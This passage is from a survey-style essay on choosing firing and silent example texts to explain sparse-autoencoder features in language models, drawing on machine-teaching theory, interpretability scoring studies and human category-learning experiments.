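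In simulations, the topic model learned more accurately from documents chosen this way than from random ones, and the advantage was largest with few documents. But with three topics, four random documents did about as well as four chosen ones. Eaves and Shafto also scored the synopses of 1,000 films. The best synopsis for teaching a topic about war was the one for *Apocalypse Now*. The two synopses most probable under the topic model were for dramas unrelated to war. Eaves and Shafto did not test human readers.

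### When the teacher does not know the reader

All of these methods use a model of the reader, and in practice that model will be partly wrong. Dasgupta, Hsu and colleagues (2019) prove in *Teaching a black-box learner* that, in the worst case, a teacher who gets no feedback and doesn't know which readings the learner considers must show every item in the pool.

In one of their examples, each item has k scores, which are all positive if the item is positive and all negative if it is negative. The learner looks at only one score and tries to find the threshold. A teacher who knew which score that was would need to show only two items, the ones just above and just below the threshold. But the pool has 2k items, arranged so that a different pair is closest to the threshold for each score. If a teacher who doesn't know which score the learner uses leaves out any item, some learner could get that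 item wrong.

Whether a text on which the feature doesn't fire counts as close depends on what the reader pays attention to. An article about banking is close to a text about yen for a reader who thinks in topics, but not for one who looks for a number followed by a unit. A teacher who expects several kinds of reader can put all their interpretations on one list and choose examples for the whole list. This makes the page longer, at worst as long as separate sets for every kind of reader combined.

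Feedback helps a great deal. In the method of Dasgupta and colleagues, the learner forms a rule from the examples so far, and the teacher tests this rule on the entire pool. Items that the rule gets wrong gain weight, and those that keep causing mistakes are the most likely to become the next examples. The teacher needs no list of readings, only an upper limit on its length. The expected number of examples is at most about

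t · log₂(pool size) · ln(number of readings),

where t is the size of the smallest teaching set and the formula leaves out some small terms. The proof assumes that the right reading is on the learner's list and that the learner's rule always agrees with every example it has seen.

With a million texts, 1,000 readings and a smallest set of three, the full formula allows about 630 examples, which is a tiny part of the pool but far too many for a page. The set can be much smaller in practice. On one artificial dataset of 4,000 points, 19 examples gave a standard classifier nearly the same accuracy as the full data. For 60,000 images of handwritten digits, however, a similar classifier needed 4,445. The learner also has to classify the whole pool repeatedly, so Dasgupta and colleagues consider the method better suited to machines than to people. A language-model explainer could meet this requirement,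 since a judge can apply each of its descriptions to the shortlist.

More often, the teacher's knowledge of the reader is incomplete. *Understanding the Power and Limitations of Teaching with Imperfect Knowledge* (Devidze, Mansouri and colleagues, 2020) examines which mistakes matter most, using the simplified model with a constant q.

Mistakes about the starting weights do limited harm. If the teacher's estimate of every weight is within 20% of its true value, the reader's error is at most 1.5 times what the teacher intended. In the currency example, a reader who at first thought R1 (only "dollars") three times as likely as each other reading would still give R2 a 95% probability after the six examples.

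Mistakes about q can be much worse. Devidze and colleagues prove that for any such mistake, there are problems in which the reader is still wrong at least half the time. If a contradiction only halves a reading's weight, the six currency examples leave R2 at 55%, and R2 needs 21 examples to pass 97%. A teacher who underestimates how much a contradiction lowers a reading's weight will show far more examples than the reader needs.

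Simulations by Singla and colleagues were more encouraging. A teacher whose estimate of the learner's sensitivity lay anywhere in a fivefold range did as well as one who knew the true value. Devidze and colleagues offer a possible explanation, since they found that stopping at the wrong time was a bigger problem than choosing the wrong texts. Their remedy is to use the reader's actual progress to decide when to stop. For a feature page, this means testing a few readers on new texts and adding examples if they still make mistakes.

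Devidze and colleagues also consider a teacher who has labels for only part of the pool, as a teacher with a shortlist does. If that part is drawn at random and is large enough, the reader's error stays low, but the teacher may need a larger set because the most useful examples are missing. In one illustration, the teacher needs six examples instead of two after losing two points near the boundary. In simulations with 160 images of butterflies and moths, teaching still worked well when the teacher had labels for only half of them. The proof does not cover a shortlist chosen to favour texts where the feature fires and similar texts where it does not.

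Teaching is harder when the teacher's view of the items differs from the reader's. For features, this happens when the judge and the reader apply the same description differently. The guarantee is then weaker, although the simulations again showed little harm. Using the same language model as judge and explainer should reduce the mismatch for that explainer, but may not do so for human readers.

### The nearest work on network features

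Several systems already collect rival readings of a feature and test them. The system built by Han and colleagues comes closest. For one feature in the model Gemma 2 2B, it confirmed that the feature fires on locks in computer code, which stop two processes from using the same data at once. The feature did not fire on a test sentence about a man turning the lock on a door, so that sentence would make a good close silent example. But the system writes its own texts to test one reading at a time, and does not search for a small set of texts that would let somebody else tell all the readings apart.

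In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026), language-model agents propose several readings of a feature and rank them on seven measures. A teacher also needs to rank the texts. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) replaces the pool with a model that generates texts to activate a given feature. The model failed to activate 11% of the 512 features tested. For the rest, it can supply activating texts that a pool lacks, but it is meant to produce strong activation rather than texts on which the readings disagree.

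A related problem is how to explain a model's output by showing some of the training documents that influenced it. In *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) found that common ways of choosing these documents often did worse than choosing at random. Taking the highest-ranked documents used the available space poorly, and a strategy that balanced influence with representativeness did better. The same could happen with features, so tests of the procedure should compare its sets with random ones that have the same number of firing and silent texts.

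## Which firing and silent examples to show an explainer

Searching the pool separately for each feature takes too much computation when an autoencoder has a million features, so people who explain features in bulk choose examples by a fixed rule, such as taking the ten texts where the feature fires most strongly or 40 random firings. Paulo and colleagues compared several rules for choosing firing examples. There is less evidence about silent examples, and the most detailed study of them used images.

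### Detection and fuzzing scores

The comparison covered more than 500 features, mostly from an autoencoder trained on the language model Gemma 2 9B. For each feature, an explainer (Llama 3.1 70B) was given 40 excerpts of 32 tokens and wrote a description. The same model then judged 200 other excerpts. The feature fired in 100 of these, ten from each tenth of its firings ranked by strength. The other 100 were random excerpts in which it was silent.

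In the detection test, the judge reads the description and five shuffled excerpts, and says for each excerpt whether the feature should fire there. Because firing and silent excerpts are equally common, the accuracy is

detection score = ½ · (share of firing texts accepted + share of silent texts rejected).

Guessing gives 0.5, and randomly assigned descriptions had a median of 0.51.

Narrow descriptions lose far more points on this test than wide ones. In the currency example, suppose dollars account for half of the firings. R1 (only "dollars") matches half of the firing texts and none of the silent ones, so it scores 0.75. If one random excerpt in ten mentions a quantity or finance, R5 (quantities or finance) scores 0.95, even though it wrongly includes kilograms and banks.

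The fuzzing test checks a description against individual words instead of whole passages. Each excerpt has some tokens marked, either those on which the feature fires or others, and the judge says whether the marks fit the description. This can also be too easy. One description, about web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 because the judge saw either marked addresses or marked words unrelated to addresses. When the judge had to predict the activation of every token, its predictions correlated with the real activations at only 0.19.

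Fuzzing and detection each take at most a fifth of the compute needed to predict every token, and their scores agree reasonably well with human ratings. When people rated how well 81 descriptions fitted 700 texts, their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores and 0.59 with detection scores.

Paulo and Belrose (2026) warn in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* that such scores mix the quality of a description with how easy the feature is to interpret. This matters less when comparing ways of choosing examples, since the features stay the same and only the examples change.

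### The strongest texts or a wider sample

The table gives the median scores that Paulo and colleagues found for three ways of choosing the firing examples. The last column is for a third test, in which a small model measures how similar each excerpt is to the description. Its score is the probability that a random firing excerpt is more similar to the description than a random silent one.

| Firing examples shown | Detection | Fuzzing | Similarity |
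|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest only | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Random firings | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Equal numbers from each strength band | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.68 |

The wider samples did slightly better on detection and fuzzing. For comparison, replacing the explainer with a model about a ninth of its size lowered detection by 0.04 and fuzzing by 0.06. Differences between features were much larger. With examples from every strength band, the middle half of the detection scores ranged from 0.64 to 0.85.

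The texts on which the feature fires most strongly did best on the similarity test. This may be because they lead to short, concrete descriptions, which resemble the texts more than general descriptions do.

Descriptions based on the strongest texts were better at rejecting silent texts than those based on wider samples, but they missed more of the firing ones, a trade-off the medians don't show. Both kinds became less accurate as the firings got weaker, though accuracy fell less steeply for descriptions based on wider samples.

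The test favours the wider samples because it draws its firing texts equally from every strength band. EleutherAI had found the same advantage in 2024 with GPT-2 features, and remarked that scores should rise when the explainer's examples have the same distribution as the test. Paulo and colleagues add that a test on only the strongest texts would not have revealed the weakness of descriptions based on those texts.

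If the teacher sets the threshold above zero, every firing example should exceed it, because weaker firings count as silent.

### Why each kind of sample fails

A list of the texts where a feature fires most strongly may rule out few explanations of it, as one Neuronpedia feature page shows. The page ranks excerpts by activation strength, and in nine near the top the feature fires on the token "Del". Five of these mention the firm Deloitte, and the others mention Delhi, Delray Beach, the software Delphi and the cricketer Cameron Delport. All nine activations are between 49.8 and 50.9.

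These nine excerpts rule out the explanation that the feature fires only on "Deloitte". They don't show whether it also fires on "Del" at the start of an ordinary word, or whether its weaker firings involve "Del" at all. Answering the first question requires a text that contains such a word, labelled with whether the feature fires on it. A firing example from lower down the list would help with the second.

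One text about Buffy is enough to rule out the narrow explanation "buffers" for the feature that fires on both buffers and Buffy. With examples from the whole range, the fuzzing score rose from 0.80 to 0.95, and the detection score also rose.

Paulo and colleagues also give a case where the wider sample led to a much worse description. From the texts where the feature fired most strongly, the explainer wrote that it fires on food and events with food, often leftovers. This description scored 0.89 on both detection and fuzzing. From examples across the whole range of firing strengths, the explainer wrote that the feature fires on tokens near prepositions, articles, and words for possession or quantity. This description scored 0.54 on detection and 0.57 on fuzzing, which is close to guessing.

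The food description was imperfect but fitted most of the firing texts. A detection score of 0.89 means about 22 mistakes in 200 texts, so it must have fitted at least 78 of the 100 firing texts. In a random sample of 40 firings, as many as nine might therefore have had no obvious link to food. If the explainer looks for something that all 40 share, those few texts rule out "food" and leave only much wider readings, which firing examples can never rule out.

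The prompt probably makes this worse. Paulo and colleagues tell the explainer to describe concisely what the examples have in common and not to list several possible interpretations. It may ignore uninformative examples, but it has to work out which ones those are.

Some of the vague descriptions are nearly useless. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* uses the same procedure, and its description of one English feature begins "The text contains a wide variety of conversational and narrative fragments".

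Judged by that study's average figures, however, its descriptions were more often too narrow than too wide. Their precision was 0.85, meaning that the feature fired in 85% of the cases where the judge expected it to. Their recall was only 0.64, so the judge missed 36% of the firings. But these figures cover only features that are very active in one language, and high precision is easy to achieve when the silent texts are unlike the firing ones.

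Two Neuronpedia descriptions examined in *SAEExplainer* were too broad. One was for the Dart feature. The other described a feature as firing on third-person singular verbs, when it fires on the word "Hates" in film titles. Only a silent text, such as one containing "she runs", could have ruled out the broader reading.

### How many firing examples to show

More firing examples help up to a point. Paulo and colleagues report these medians:

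| Firing examples | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| 20 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| 40 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| 60 | 0.73 | 0.75 |

A simple calculation suggests why the gains run out. If one sense of a feature accounts for a share s of its firings, the probability that n random firings include no example of it is

(1 − s)ⁿ.

If a sense makes up 5% of the firings, the chance that no example shows it is 60% with 10 examples, 36% with 20, 13% with 40 and 5% with 60. By 40 examples, the set usually includes every sense that affects the score much, so further examples are mostly redundant. The slight drop in score at 60 may be noise or the effect of a longer prompt.

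The same formula explains why random sampling did about as well as sampling from every strength band. With 40 random firings, the chance of having none from the weakest tenth is 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%, but with ten it is 35%. Sampling from every band is therefore more useful when there is room for only a few examples.

### Where to find silent examples

Random silent texts are the easiest to collect but the least useful to an explainer. Paulo and colleagues point out that these texts can't show whether a feature fires on a word in general or only in certain contexts, because they rarely contain the word. If a word occurs once in 100,000 tokens, the chance that at least one of 100 random 32-token excerpts contains it is only about 3%.

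One remedy is to search for silent texts that are close in meaning to the firing ones. The documentation of delphi, EleutherAI's software library for explaining features, describes how to do this. According to *Automated Interpretability*, the program:

1. uses a small language model to turn every firing and silent excerpt into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that excerpts with similar meanings get similar lists
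2. builds an index of the embeddings that it can search quickly
3. looks up the silent excerpts nearest to the firing ones.

For the currency feature, a search like this might find "the bank closed", which rules out R4 (money and finance). The search is less suited to features that depend on grammar, because an embedding summarises a whole excerpt and its nearest neighbours tend to share its topic. For the feature that fires on "is" in certain sentences, the search would find texts on the same subjects, which might not contain "is" in a different kind of sentence.

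Ma and colleagues test descriptions on sentences that are similar to the firing examples but on which the feature stays silent. They report that these sentences disprove wrong descriptions more effectively and expose biases in existing methods. In their view, existing descriptions are too broad and too often based on the assumption that a feature has only one sense.

They changed how the explainer works as well as how they test it. The explainer writes each description as separate components instead of a single sentence, and refines it repeatedly by following a tree of alternatives. Both changes improved the descriptions. Separate components also remove one reason for vagueness, because the explainer no longer has to find one phrase that covers unrelated senses.

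Another source is texts on which a similar feature fires, one whose direction is at a small angle to that of the feature being taught. This method works particularly well when the autoencoder has divided one concept among several features. If one feature fires on American currency and another on Asian currencies, texts that activate the second show the reader where the first stops firing. Paulo and colleagues cite work in which many descriptions failed to distinguish a feature from its nearest neighbours.

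Two similar features can also fire on the same text, so the teacher must check that the feature being taught is silent on each text used as a silent example. EleutherAI did not fully allow for this overlap in its first trial of the method and moved the results to an appendix.

If random texts rarely contain the right word, a simpler method is to search the pool for the words on which the feature fires and keep the excerpts where it is silent. For the "stop" feature, this would find "please stop" and "bus stop". The search needs no embeddings, but it finds nothing if the feature fires on every occurrence of the word, in which case the word itself may be the rule.

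If the pool has no suitable texts, a language model can write some. In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a model writes counterexamples, including texts on a feature's supposed topic that don't activate it. EleutherAI found that models are not good at consistently writing texts that almost contain a concept, and suggested replacing the words a feature fires on with synonyms. Since the network labels every text, a bad attempt wastes some computation but doesn't lead to a wrong label.

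Each method tends to rule out different mistaken readings of a feature. Texts with similar meanings are best for ruling out readings that are too broad in topic, and texts with the same words are best for ruling out readings that ignore context. Texts that activate a similar feature are best for ruling out readings that cover several neighbouring features. A set drawn from only one of these sources may fail to rule out the other mistaken readings.

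A silent text can also be too close to the firing ones. A search for the nearest silent texts will turn up the kind that Tian and colleagues found, which people can't tell from firing ones. Before using a silent text, the teacher should be able to say how it differs from the firing ones, or find several silent texts that differ from them in the same way.

### Silent examples in the explainer's prompt

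Most researchers who collect close silent texts use them to score finished descriptions. In *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026) instead gave close silent examples to the explainer. They studied neurons and autoencoder features in networks that process images.

Objects often appear together in images. If the images that activate a neuron most strongly show cats in cardboard boxes, an explainer may call it a cat neuron when it responds to boxes. The researchers therefore used embeddings, as delphi does for text, to match each of these images with the most similar image that activated the neuron only weakly. They showed the explainer one grid of the strongly activating images and one of the weakly activating ones, and asked for concepts present in the first and absent from the second.

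They tested explainers of three sizes from each of two generations of InternVL, a model family that reads images and text. When shown both grids, the explainers proposed labels that were more specific and fitted the neurons better than when shown firing images alone. The benefit was greatest where irrelevant objects often appeared alongside the right one.

One of their tests would expose a label that is too broad by using an image generator to make pictures that fit the label and measuring how strongly the neuron responds to them. If a box neuron were labeled "cat", most of the generated pictures would contain no box, so the neuron would respond weakly. The detection test with random silent texts does not include this kind of check.

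Comparing firing examples with silent ones can also remove too much. FALCON, an earlier method that Bouanani and colleagues discuss, collects labels for the firing images and for similar silent ones, then deletes every label that appears in both lists, even if the concept is partly relevant.

Bouanani and colleagues use a gentler form of subtraction when they choose the best label from a list, and its algebra shows where the loss comes from. Suppose the embedding of a firing image is a mixture α·c + β·f, where c stands for the box, f for the cat, and α and β for how much of each is present. The matching silent image shows only the cat. If c and f both have length one, subtracting a fraction γ of what the two images share leaves

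α·c + (1 − γ)·β·f − γ·α·⟨c, f⟩·f,

where ⟨c, f⟩ measures how much the embeddings of "box" and "cat" overlap. With γ = 0, nothing changes. With γ = 1, the cat's own contribution, β·f, is gone, but the last term has also removed the part of "box" that overlaps with "cat". The researchers therefore keep γ adjustable.

A prompt has no such setting, but an explainer could make the same mistake. Given "twenty dollars" and "forty yen" as firing examples and several texts about banks as silent ones, it may propose R3, that the feature fires on any unit after a number. Adding "six kilograms" as a silent example prevents this. Silent examples should therefore break different conditions of the rule, as they do in a smallest teaching set.

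For text, delphi has an explainer that puts both firing and silent examples into one prompt, so that the description is less likely to mention things that silent texts also contain. The library uses it automatically when the user turns on the search for silent texts with similar meanings. The sample code in *Automated Interpretability* allows up to 15 firing and 5 silent examples. The documentation gives no scores, so we can't tell from it how much the silent examples help.

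Adding silent examples may have drawbacks as well as benefits. In 2024, EleutherAI tried giving explainers extra information, such as the words that a feature promotes. Scores did not improve significantly, and the explainers tended to focus on irrelevant details and write vaguer descriptions. This is only weak evidence about silent examples, because the extra information did not include any and the trials used Llama 3 70B, which is far weaker than current models.

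Silent examples also take up space, but this seems to be a small problem. From the figures for different numbers of examples, cutting the firing examples from 40 to 20 appears to lower the median detection score by only 0.02, and it leaves room for 20 silent examples.

### What current tools show

Explainers and human readers usually see firing examples only. The system in *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) avoids examples altogether and turns a feature's direction straight into a description. Current recipes that do use examples differ mainly in how far down the range of activations they go:

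| Procedure | Firing examples | Silent examples |
|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia feature page | strongest first | none |
| Paulo and colleagues | 40, from the whole range | none |
| *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* | up to 30: the 10 strongest and 5 from each quarter of the activations | none |
| *DECODE* (2026) | 20: 5 from each of four strength bands | none |
| delphi with silent examples turned on | up to 15 | up to 5 |

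*DECODE* diagnoses where automatic explanations go wrong. It takes its examples from Neuronpedia and has three explainers describe each feature independently, which also produces competing descriptions that a teacher could use. Like Paulo and colleagues, it uses random silent texts for scoring.

A Neuronpedia page from September 2026 still has no panel for texts on which the feature is silent. Visitors can type their own text into the test box, but they have to think of one that might not make the feature fire.

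Better examples would correct only some of the errors that explainers make. Parkhamchuk and Payne, in *automating interpretability with agents 2*, found that descriptions from delphi failed 38% of the time. Some of the failed descriptions missed texts on which the feature fires, and a wider sample of examples could help with those. Others described a feature by its inputs when its effect on the output was the important part, contained factual errors, or were hard for people to read.

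### A mix for 40 excerpts

A teacher who has collected rival readings and marked a shortlist doesn't need a fixed recipe, because the greedy method decides how many examples of each kind to use. For the many features where this is too expensive, the following mix of 40 excerpts seems reasonable:

| Number | Kind of excerpt | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | strongest firings, without near-duplicates | make the main pattern obvious |
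| 18 | random firings, 2 from each of the nine weaker tenths | rule out readings that are too narrow |
| 6 | silent, close in meaning to firing texts | rule out readings that cover the whole topic |
| 6 | silent, containing the words on which the feature fires | rule out readings that ignore context |
| 4 | silent, but a similar feature fires | separate the feature from its neighbours |

Nobody appears to have tested this mix, and the exact numbers are a guess. The buffer and food features support combining strong and weak firings, because they fail with opposite samples. EleutherAI also tried combining them, with 20 examples from the top 200 and 20 from all the firings, though its broad conclusion favoured sampling evenly. The theory and the experiments with images support including silent examples. The mix leaves out random silent texts because one sentence about how often the feature fires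 gives the explainer the same information.

The proportions should depend on the feature. If it always fires on the same few words, the most useful silent examples are texts containing those words. If it fires on many different words within one topic, texts close in meaning to the firing examples are more useful. When one of the searches finds nothing suitable, another kind of silent text can fill its places. If the threshold is above zero, the tenths should cover only firings above the threshold, and the silent texts should not come from just below it.

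The prompt also has to change, because an explainer that looks for what all 40 excerpts have in common will fail when 16 of them are silent. The prompt should label each excerpt as firing or silent, include an instruction to find what the firing ones contain that the silent ones lack, and allow a list if the feature has several senses. It should also include a note that a few weak firings may not fit the main pattern. Otherwise a handful of odd texts could again change the explanation from "food" to "tokens near prepositions".

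A smaller set of ten excerpts would have two of the strongest firings, four from different strength bands, and four silent texts. Two of the silent texts could be close in meaning to the firing ones, and two could contain the same words. Each example matters more in a smaller set, so it is worth checking by hand that no two rule out the same mistake.

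## What helps people learn a boundary from examples

Once a teacher has chosen the excerpts for a page, they still have to decide what order to put them in and what to point out in each one. People read one excerpt at a time and forget some of them, so these choices could affect what they learn. Nobody seems to have tested this with network features, but researchers have taught people to recognise mushrooms, insects and butterflies, and to predict the answers of AI systems. One group has also taught chess grandmasters concepts it found inside a network.

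### Borderline mushrooms

In the theory, the best way to teach a threshold is to show the two items closest to it, one on each side. Basu and Christensen (2013), in *Teaching Classification Boundaries to Humans*, tested this kind of advice on people, and it worked badly. Participants learned to sort cartoon mushrooms of different sizes into safe and poisonous ones, using a made-up rule based on a weighted sum of the mushrooms' measurements. In a pilot with three measurements, 13 people who learned from the mushrooms closest to the boundary classified new ones with 53.6% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy after training on random mushrooms was 71.7%. Participants also complained that the borderline mushrooms were frustrating and confusing.

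Every label in the borderline lesson was correct, and a computer with exact measurements could have located the rule precisely from them. But a person who sees two similar mushrooms with opposite labels can't easily tell which measurement made the difference.

In the main experiment, the mushrooms varied in stem width, stem height, cap width and cap height. The 54 people who completed it each learned two rules, one from random mushrooms and the other with some extra help. For each rule, they guessed whether each of 30 mushrooms was safe, learning the answer after each guess, and then classified 20 new ones. The earlier mushrooms stayed on the screen in two columns, so people could look back at them.

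Basu and Christensen tried three kinds of help, alone or in combination:

- a coloured square that showed how close each mushroom was to the boundary, from green (easy) to red (hard)
- an order from easy to hard, which kept the hardest mushrooms back until about the 20th example
- a program that estimated which kinds of mushroom the learner had mastered and picked examples from the rest.

| Help | People | Change in accuracy | p-value |
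|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured squares | 13 | −9 points | 0.12 |
| Program that looked for weak spots | 14 | −5 points | 0.43 |
| Coloured squares and easy-to-hard order | 16 | +8 points | 0.08 |
| All three | 11 | +12 points | 0.007 |

With all three kinds of help, accuracy rose from 61% to 73%. This is the only result that stayed statistically significant after correcting for four comparisons. When used alone, the program that looked for weak spots picked many hard mushrooms, and the people it taught did worse than usual on the easiest mushrooms in the test. It seems to have helped only when easy examples came first.

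The study can't fully establish whether the easy-to-hard order or the coloured squares caused the improvement, because no group had that order without the squares. However, the squares may have done harm, since 9 of 12 people who saw them in a random order preferred the lesson without them. Also, 36 of the 90 people recruited did not finish, so the results may not hold for less patient readers.

In the random lessons, people's guesses stopped improving after about 15 mushrooms. Adding more examples of the same kind might therefore have achieved little.

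### Why teachers start with clear cases

People also avoid the boundary when they teach. Khan, Zhu and Mutlu, in *How Do Humans Teach*, asked 31 people to teach a humanlike robot which objects a person can pick up with one hand. The participants first arranged photos of objects from least to most graspable and decided where the boundary lay. Then they held photos up to the robot and told it each one's label, using as few photos as they felt necessary.

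A perfect learner would have needed only two photos, one from each side of the boundary, but the participants used about eight on average. Twenty started with the most graspable object, six started with the least graspable, and nobody started near the boundary. Most said afterwards that they wanted to start with clear examples.

Fourteen people mostly started with objects from the extremes of the scale and moved gradually towards the boundary. Another 14 mostly worked along the scale in one direction, and the remaining three showed only graspable objects. All three were among the 16 people who were free to explain their choices in their own words. Khan and colleagues think these three may have felt that their explanation made negative examples unnecessary. People who make feature pages could also leave out negative examples if they print a written description above the examples.

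The robot did not learn anything, so the experiment shows how people teach but not whether their method works. Khan and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why the method might work. The photos differ in many ways, and a learner may focus on the wrong difference.

In their model, each item has d properties with values between 0 and 1, and it is positive if the first property is at least ½. The learner always uses a rule about a single property, and picks it at random from all such rules that fit the examples so far. The teacher shows a positive item whose first property has the value a and a negative item for which it is 1 − a. The other properties take random values. After these two examples, the learner's expected error is

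error = (2(a − ½)² + c) / (2(2a − 1 + c)),

where c is the sum of the differences between the two items in the irrelevant properties. Two random values differ by ⅓ on average, so c is about 3 if there are ten properties.

With c at 3, a pair at the boundary (a = ½) gives an error of 50%, which is no better than guessing. The pair fixes the threshold for the right property exactly, but so many rules about other properties still fit that the learner almost always picks one of those. A pair at the extremes (a = 1) lets more rules about the right property fit, and these rules are wrong only a quarter of the time on average. This reduces the error to 44%. The error is lowest when a is 0.94.

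Further examples quickly rule out the irrelevant properties, and the best pair then moves towards the boundary. With the model's average value of c at each stage, the best pairs for ten properties are:

| Pair | Value in the positive item | Value in the negative item |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| 2nd | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| 3rd | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 4th | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| 5th | 0.55 | 0.45 |

If only one property could matter, c would be zero and the teacher should start at the boundary. Basu and Christensen describe an earlier experiment by Castro and others that fits this. People had to find a boundary between drawings of eggs that varied in only one respect, and they learned best when a program kept halving the interval that could contain the boundary.

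The formula also shows how to use close examples without confusing the learner. Because c adds up the differences in irrelevant properties, it is zero for two items that match in all of them. It is close to zero for a pair of near misses such as 12345 and 1234, so little else could explain the change of label. The theory's advice therefore fails mainly when the examples differ in many ways at once, as the borderline mushrooms did.

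Memory is another reason to hold back borderline cases. People seem to judge a new case by recalling a few similar ones, and recalling an ambiguous one can mislead them. Giguère and Love found in 2013 that people classified better after training on idealised categories in which ambiguous cases stood out less, even though this made the training cases less representative. This research deals with uncertain judgements, such as who will win a match or whether a mammogram shows a tumour. A network always gives the same text the same activation, so the finding may apply less strongly to features.

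These results are another reason to leave out texts whose activation is just above or below the threshold, and silent texts that people can't tell from firing ones. They aren't a reason to leave out close silent examples that people can easily tell from firing ones, such as "six kilograms" beside "twenty dollars". Similarly, the students in the rectangle game could use points just outside the edge because they knew what shape to look for and could see where each point lay.

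A good first example of a text where the feature doesn't fire resembles the firing texts in most respects and differs obviously in the one that determines whether the feature fires. An unrelated text such as "the cat slept" is of little use, however clear it looks.

### Marking what decides the label

A teacher can also point to the part of an example that decides its label. In *Teaching Categories to Human Learners with Visual Explanations*, Mac Aodha, Su and colleagues (2018) did this with images. After a learner guessed a butterfly's species, the program gave the answer and highlighted the parts of the image responsible for it, such as the black band on a viceroy's wing or the white spots on a queen's. On average, people taught this way did better on new images than people taught by existing methods, which only give the label.

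The highlights came from a trained image classifier, so no expert had to draw them. The program gave priority to images with small, sharply defined highlights. It also gave priority to typical images, because Mac Aodha and colleagues had noticed that Singla and colleagues' method tended to pick outliers. An unusual image may in theory eliminate many wrong rules, but a learner may not be able to apply what it shows to ordinary images.

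In *Near-Optimal Machine Teaching via Explanatory Teaching Sets*, Chen, Mac Aodha and colleagues (2018) explain why highlighting helps. They model a learner who first decides which part of an example to look at and then decides what that part means. A learner who guesses wrongly can't tell from the label alone which decision was wrong. They prove that for some problems the best lesson without explanations is arbitrarily many times worse than the best lesson with them. Explanations also made teaching considerably faster in trials with simulated learners and online workers.

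If a reader believes that a feature responds to one word in a 32-word excerpt, labelling the excerpt "fires" leaves 32 candidates, but marking the right word leaves only one. Feature pages already mark the tokens on which a feature fires, but the firing can also depend on earlier words that are unmarked. For a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", the page would mark "stop" but not the earlier word that distinguishes "don't stop" from "please stop". A teacher can find such words by replacing each earlier word in turn, running the new text through the network, and noting which replacements stop the feature from firing. The page can then mark the words found this way in a second colour.

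Silent texts have no firing token to mark, so the natural choice is to mark the word that would have misled the reader, such as "kilograms" in "six kilograms" or "stop" in "bus stop". Without a mark, a reader may not notice why the text is there.

It may also help to tell readers what they can ignore. In *XAI with Machine Teaching When Humans Are (Not) Informed* (Håvardstun, Ferri and colleagues, 2023), people had to work out logical rules that an image classifier had learned about letters, which could also be rotated or resized. They did this better with examples picked by a teaching program than with random ones. The researchers also studied the effect of telling people which properties mattered. In the model of Khan and colleagues, such a hint would make c smaller, so the lesson could move to the boundary sooner. A feature page could give a similar hint, such as that capital letters make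 no difference, provided somebody has checked this on the network.

### Predicting a classifier's answers

Learning about a feature differs from learning about butterflies because a feature may not follow any familiar category, and the reader has to learn what the network does even when it seems wrong. Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, studied this problem with ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. People saw an image and two category names and predicted which name the classifier had chosen, without being told whether they were right.

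Some of the 631 participants also saw four example images, two from each category. A program had chosen these by estimating how strongly different examples would lead a reader to the classifier's answer, as in the Bayesian model of a helpful teacher. Some saw heat maps of the parts of each image that had influenced the classifier. The table compares people who had no explanation with people who had both helpful examples and heat maps:

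| Correct predictions | No explanation (76 people) | Examples and heat maps (66 people) |
|---|---|---|
| When the classifier was right | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| When the classifier was wrong | 32.5% | 44.0% |
| Overall | 49.8% | 55.0% |

Without an explanation, people mostly expected the classifier to give the same answer they would, especially for familiar categories. Explanations weakened this expectation, but people's predictions improved only modestly overall. The classifier was wrong in two thirds of the trials, so someone who always predicted a mistake would have scored 67%.

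The examples and the heat maps had different effects. On average, adding examples made no significant difference. But when the classifier was right, helpful examples led to better predictions than random ones, especially for categories that people didn't know well. The program's estimate of how helpful the examples were also predicted how well people did in these cases, so unhelpful examples made their predictions worse. When the classifier was wrong, even helpful examples had no clear effect.

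The heat maps helped people predict the classifier's mistakes but made them less accurate at predicting its correct answers. For instance, the classifier labeled one picture of a barn as a flagpole. The heat map showed that the weathervane had influenced the classifier more than the building had, which gave people a reason to expect a mistake.

Readers of a feature page may make the same assumption and expect the feature to match their own idea of, say, money. If so, typical examples will work best where the feature matches that idea. Where it doesn't, readers probably need to see the exception with the unexpected part marked.

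In a separate study, people clearly preferred helpful examples to misleading ones but only slightly preferred them to random ones. Asking readers which examples they like is therefore a weak way to choose between two reasonable sets.

In *Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Yang, Folke and Shafto (2021) argue that every method of explaining AI relies on a model of the reader, whether or not its makers have written one down. They recommend testing that model separately from the rest of the method.

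### Guessing first and writing down the rule

In the mushroom lessons, people had to guess before they saw each label. Singla and colleagues also had online workers guess first when teaching them to recognise butterflies, woodpeckers and two invented insects. The insects differed in head size and in how strongly the head's colour contrasted with the body. They report that their program taught workers effectively. Programs designed for the perfect learner of the classical theory were less reliable.

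These experiments don't show how much the guessing itself contributed, because every participant guessed. But a teacher can use a wrong guess to choose the next example, and the program that looked for weak spots in the mushroom experiment depended on this.

Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag added written rules in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*. Their participants answered questions about short passages and could hand any question to a simulated AI. The AI was always right on some of 11 topics and always wrong on the others, so participants had to learn which topics it could handle.

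One group of 50 people worked through nine teaching examples. After each one, they saw the right answer, the AI's answer, and ten words typical of similar passages. They also saw a pair of contrasting passages that showed how far the lesson extended, one that the AI got right and one that it got wrong. Then they wrote a one-sentence rule. They could look at their rules during the test of 15 new questions.

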